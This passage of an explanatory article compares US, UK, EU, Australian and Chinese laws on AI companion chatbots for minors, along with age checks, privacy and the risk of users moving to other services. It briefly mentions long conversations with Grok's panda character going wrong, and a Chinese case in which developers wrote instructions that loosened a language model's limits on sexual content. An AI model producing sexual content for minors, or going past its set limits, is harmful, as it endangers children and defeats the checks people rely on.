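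The law's duties are lighter than its broad definition suggests. If a company knows that a user is a minor, it must tell them that the chatbot is AI, and at least every three hours it must repeat this and remind them to take a break. It must also take reasonable measures to prevent the chatbot from producing sexually explicit images or telling the minor to engage in sexual conduct.

Those last two rules might not cover erotic roleplay in text, because a fictional scene is not an image and not necessarily an instruction to the reader. The duties towards minors also apply only when the company knows the user's age, and the law doesn't require it to check, so a child whom the software misclassifies as an adult would get none of these protections. From July 2027, companies must also report how many crisis referrals they issue.

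New York passed a much stricter law. Governor Kathy Hochul signed S 9051 on October 28, 2026, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027. *S. 9051--B* (New York State Senate, 2026) defines a "covered AI companion" as any generative AI system that people can talk or write to and that gives "ongoing, adaptive responses to user inputs". The definition doesn't mention social needs or relationships, and it plainly includes ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok.

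The law's exemptions would not cover general-purpose chatbots, because a research or technical assistant is exempt only if it can't answer questions on other subjects.

The law forbids 12 kinds of chatbot features for minors. A chatbot must not suggest that it is human or has human emotions, imply a personal relationship with the user, or ask about the user's feelings unprompted. It must not flatter the user, give personal opinions, encourage secrecy, describe sexually explicit conduct, or use personal information from an earlier session or from more than 12 hours ago.

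If Marta were 15 and lived in New York, the law would still let Alder help her with tonight's bread, but he could not call himself her friend, ask whether she was sad, or remember that her sister visits on Sundays. It is unclear whether he could remember that her loaf collapsed, because the law doesn't define which matters are "personal to the user".

Some of the bans, read literally, also cover ordinary schoolwork. A chatbot that played Lady Macbeth for an English class would suggest that it was a human character, and one that preferred one essay opening to another might be giving a personal opinion. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum, a nonprofit that studies data protection, told the Associated Press that the wording leaves it unclear "where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins". Levy (2026), in *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior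 with kids*, also quotes Jim Steyer, who runs Common Sense Media, calling the New York measure the country's strongest AI safety bill for children.

New York also reverses California's approach to age. A company may offer the forbidden features only after using an approved method to establish that the user is not a minor. A typed birth date counts as evidence of age only if it shows that the user is a minor. Companies must offer more than one method, and at least one must either work without government ID or keep the user anonymous to the company.

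On that reading, a new ChatGPT account in New York should start with the restricted version and move to the adult one after the age check. OpenAI currently does nearly the opposite for someone who gives an adult birth date. The state's attorney general can decide by regulation which methods qualify, so it isn't yet clear whether age prediction will. Penalties run up to $25,000 per violation, and the law doesn't specify whether each message is a separate violation.

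California added a second law in September 2026 that requires companies to assess the risks their chatbots pose to children, publish the results every year and submit to independent audits (Xinhua, *New York signs law to protect children from AI chatbots*, 2026). It also bars emotionally manipulative behaviour and requires better parental controls (LaCasse, *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill*). Regular audits could reveal error rates that companies do not currently publish, while New York's list gives prosecutors more definite rules to enforce.

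### What Congress has considered

On June 29, 2026, the US House of Representatives passed the Kids Internet and Digital Safety Act, or KIDS Act, by 267 to 117. The bill would require platforms to adopt "reasonable policies" against harms such as sexual exploitation and to offer parental controls for services including chatbots. It would let states pass stricter laws, so it would not necessarily override New York's law.

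A rival Senate bill, the Kids Online Safety Act, would give platforms a "duty of care", a legal obligation to prevent harms to children such as eating disorders and depression. Its supporters think the House version is too weak. According to Roll Call's *Kids bill faces uncertainty after House passage* (2026), the relevant Senate committee had not set a date to consider the legislation when the House voted.

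Another Senate proposal, the GUARD Act, would ban AI companions for minors and make companies verify the age of every chatbot user. Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced it in October 2025. That version defined a companion partly by whether its maker had designed it to encourage or facilitate simulated friendship or emotional interaction. OpenAI could argue that it designed ChatGPT for other purposes and point to the teen mode as evidence.

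| Law or bill | What makes a chatbot a companion | Does ChatGPT count? |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 243 | It can meet social needs and sustain a relationship | Very probably |
| New York, S 9051 | It gives ongoing, adaptive replies | Yes |
| GUARD Act, as introduced | Its maker designed it to encourage or facilitate simulated relationships | Open to argument |

Most people in the interview studies built their companions on products sold for other purposes, so a test based on what a chatbot was designed for would miss those products. A test based on what a chatbot can do would cover them, but it would also cover the homework help that most teenagers use.

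### The UK, the EU, Australia and China

British law has no general category for companion chatbots. Ofcom, the regulator, has said that the Online Safety Act covers chatbots that let users share what they create, search several websites, or generate pornography. Private conversations with other chatbots may fall outside it. The Act's rules for services that publish their own pornography require strong age checks but exclude text-only material, which leaves out most erotic roleplay. In February 2026 the government said it would extend the duties on illegal content to all chatbots. That change alone would leave much of the problem in place, because a chatbot's romance with a 15-year-old user isn't necessarily illegal content.

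The EU's AI Act applies to both general-purpose chatbots and companion platforms. It bans systems that exploit a person's age in ways that distort their behaviour and are likely to cause significant harm. Since August 2026 it has also required chatbots to make clear that they are AI. Neither rule sets a minimum age. In November 2025 the European Parliament called for a minimum age of 16 for AI companions unless parents consent, but its resolution is not binding.

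Australia regulates chatbots mainly by what they can produce. Industry codes that took effect in March 2026 require age checks where a chatbot could give children sexually explicit material or content about self-harm. This avoids arguments over whether ChatGPT counts as a companion, but it does less about chatbots that are affectionate without being explicit.

China's internet regulator published draft rules in December 2025 for AI services that imitate a human personality and engage users emotionally. The rules could cover a general-purpose chatbot when it plays a persona. Companies would need a guardian's consent before offering emotional companionship to a minor, and would have to remind all users to take a break after two hours. If a company suspected that a user was a minor, it would have to switch the account to a mode for minors and let the user appeal, much as OpenAI does.

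China has also prosecuted the makers of a companion app. In September 2025 a Shanghai court convicted two developers of Alien Chat of producing obscene material for profit. It sentenced one developer to four years in prison and the other to 18 months. According to Chinese press reports, they had built the app on an existing language model and written instructions that loosened its limits on sexual content. Investigators sampled 12,495 exchanges from 150 paying users and classed 3,618 (29%) as obscene. The developers appealed, and a higher court began hearing the case in January 2026.

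The charge treated private conversations as obscene material produced by the developers, even though users wrote half of each exchange. It didn't depend on the users being children. Few other countries would go that far. OpenAI's adult mode would have offered broadly the same service to adults who asked for it, with an age check and under the company's rules.

### Ban minors or set rules by age?

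The case for banning minors from companion chatbots is that long conversations can go badly wrong, as they did with Grok's panda character. If companies can't reliably make a chatbot stay within its limits, keeping children away from it is safer than relying on those limits. Character.AI made a similar decision in 2025, when it ended open-ended chat for minors.

But most minors use general-purpose chatbots for other things. OpenAI says that nearly nine in ten teenagers on ChatGPT use it for learning, information, skills or productivity in a given week, and a complete ban would take those uses away. The figure doesn't measure how many of these teenagers also use it for company.

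The same concern led California's governor, Gavin Newsom, to veto a stricter bill on the day he signed SB 243. He thought the stricter bill might amount to a total ban on chatbots for minors. Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbots For Minors To Face New Restrictions in NY Bill* reports that the Business Council of New York State made the same objection to S 9051. The council speaks for companies that would have to comply, but its point about the breadth of the definition is fair.

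*Principles of Safe AI Companions for Youth* (2025) gives some support to rules that vary with the child. Yu and colleagues showed a total of 26 parents and developmental psychology experts excerpts from real conversations between young people and AI companions. Both groups judged risk by context, including how mature the young person was and how old the chatbot's character seemed. Parents tended to treat a single flirtatious line or mention of suicide as high risk, while experts looked for patterns such as growing dependence.

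Parents favoured broad oversight, while experts preferred to alert parents only in a crisis and to build other protections into the conversation itself. ChatGPT's teen mode is closer to the experts' view, since it keeps conversations private and sends notices only in high-risk situations. The study recorded adults' opinions about what would help, but it didn't test those measures or ask young people for their views.

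Setting different rules for younger and older teenagers would require more precise age estimates. OpenAI uses one mode for everyone from 13 to 17, so its software only has to distinguish minors from adults. Separate rules for 13-to-15-year-olds would add a second boundary at 16, and the software would often misclassify people near it. Those errors would be tolerable if the rules for the two groups differed only a little. It makes sense to vary how warmly a chatbot speaks or which health topics it covers, while forbidding sexual roleplay for everyone under 18.

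A complete ban on minors also depends on an age check, because a 14-year-old whom the software misclassifies as an adult can get around the ban as easily as teen mode.

### Privacy and the freedom of adults

Every age check collects data about users. Age prediction analyzes how adults and children use the product, mostly without their noticing. Verification requires more sensitive evidence but from fewer people. OpenAI lets eligible adults avoid prediction by verifying their age, so they can choose the method they find less intrusive.

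Identity checks pose a greater privacy risk to people with companions than to most users, because a check can link a real name to an account full of intimate conversations. Using an outside company such as Persona reduces that risk but doesn't remove it. In 2025 Discord, a messaging service, said that hackers might have obtained ID photos of about 70,000 users from an outside vendor that had used them to review appeals about age. Deleting photos within seven days, as Persona promises, would greatly limit the harm from a similar theft.

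Laws can effectively require such checks without mentioning them. Joe Mullin of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, argued that the KIDS Act would push companies towards ID checks and face scans, because they would be liable for minors they knew about and couldn't simply trust what users told them. New York requires companies to offer an option without ID and to delete the evidence after the check, which answers part of this objection. But an adult who refuses any check still has to accept a chatbot that can't remember personal details or express an opinion.

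Adults also lose something when companies avoid the problem by giving everyone the children's version. Many adults value their companions, and the trials so far have found no large harm to the average adult. A good age check could therefore give adults more freedom, which was OpenAI's argument for its adult mode. But OpenAI promised that freedom before it had a good enough age check.

### Moving to less restricted services

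Strict rules on ChatGPT could do harm if they push teenagers towards services with weaker rules. Whether they do harm depends on how many teenagers leave and how much worse the other services are.

Suppose a restriction cuts the risk to teenagers who stay by 90%, while those who leave face *k* times the original risk. The restriction reduces total harm only if the share who leave is below 0.9 ÷ (*k* − 0.1):

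| Risk on the other service, compared with the original | Share who can leave before total harm rises |
|---|---|
| 2 times | 47% |
| 5 times | 18% |
| 10 times | 9% |

The restriction is worthwhile even when many teenagers leave, as long as the alternative they move to is only somewhat worse. If it is ten times worse, one in ten leaving cancels the benefit. Nobody has measured how many teenagers leave or how much worse the alternative is for them, and adults who move long-standing companions are a poor guide to teenagers.

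A law that covers every commercial chatbot has an advantage over one company's teen mode because it also makes the easiest alternatives safer. This favors New York's broad definition. A law that covered only Replika and Character.AI could send teenagers to ChatGPT or Grok, and one that covered only the largest general-purpose chatbots could send them to Replika or Character.AI. None of these laws could do much about a model that runs on a teenager's own computer, though setting one up takes more effort than opening another app.
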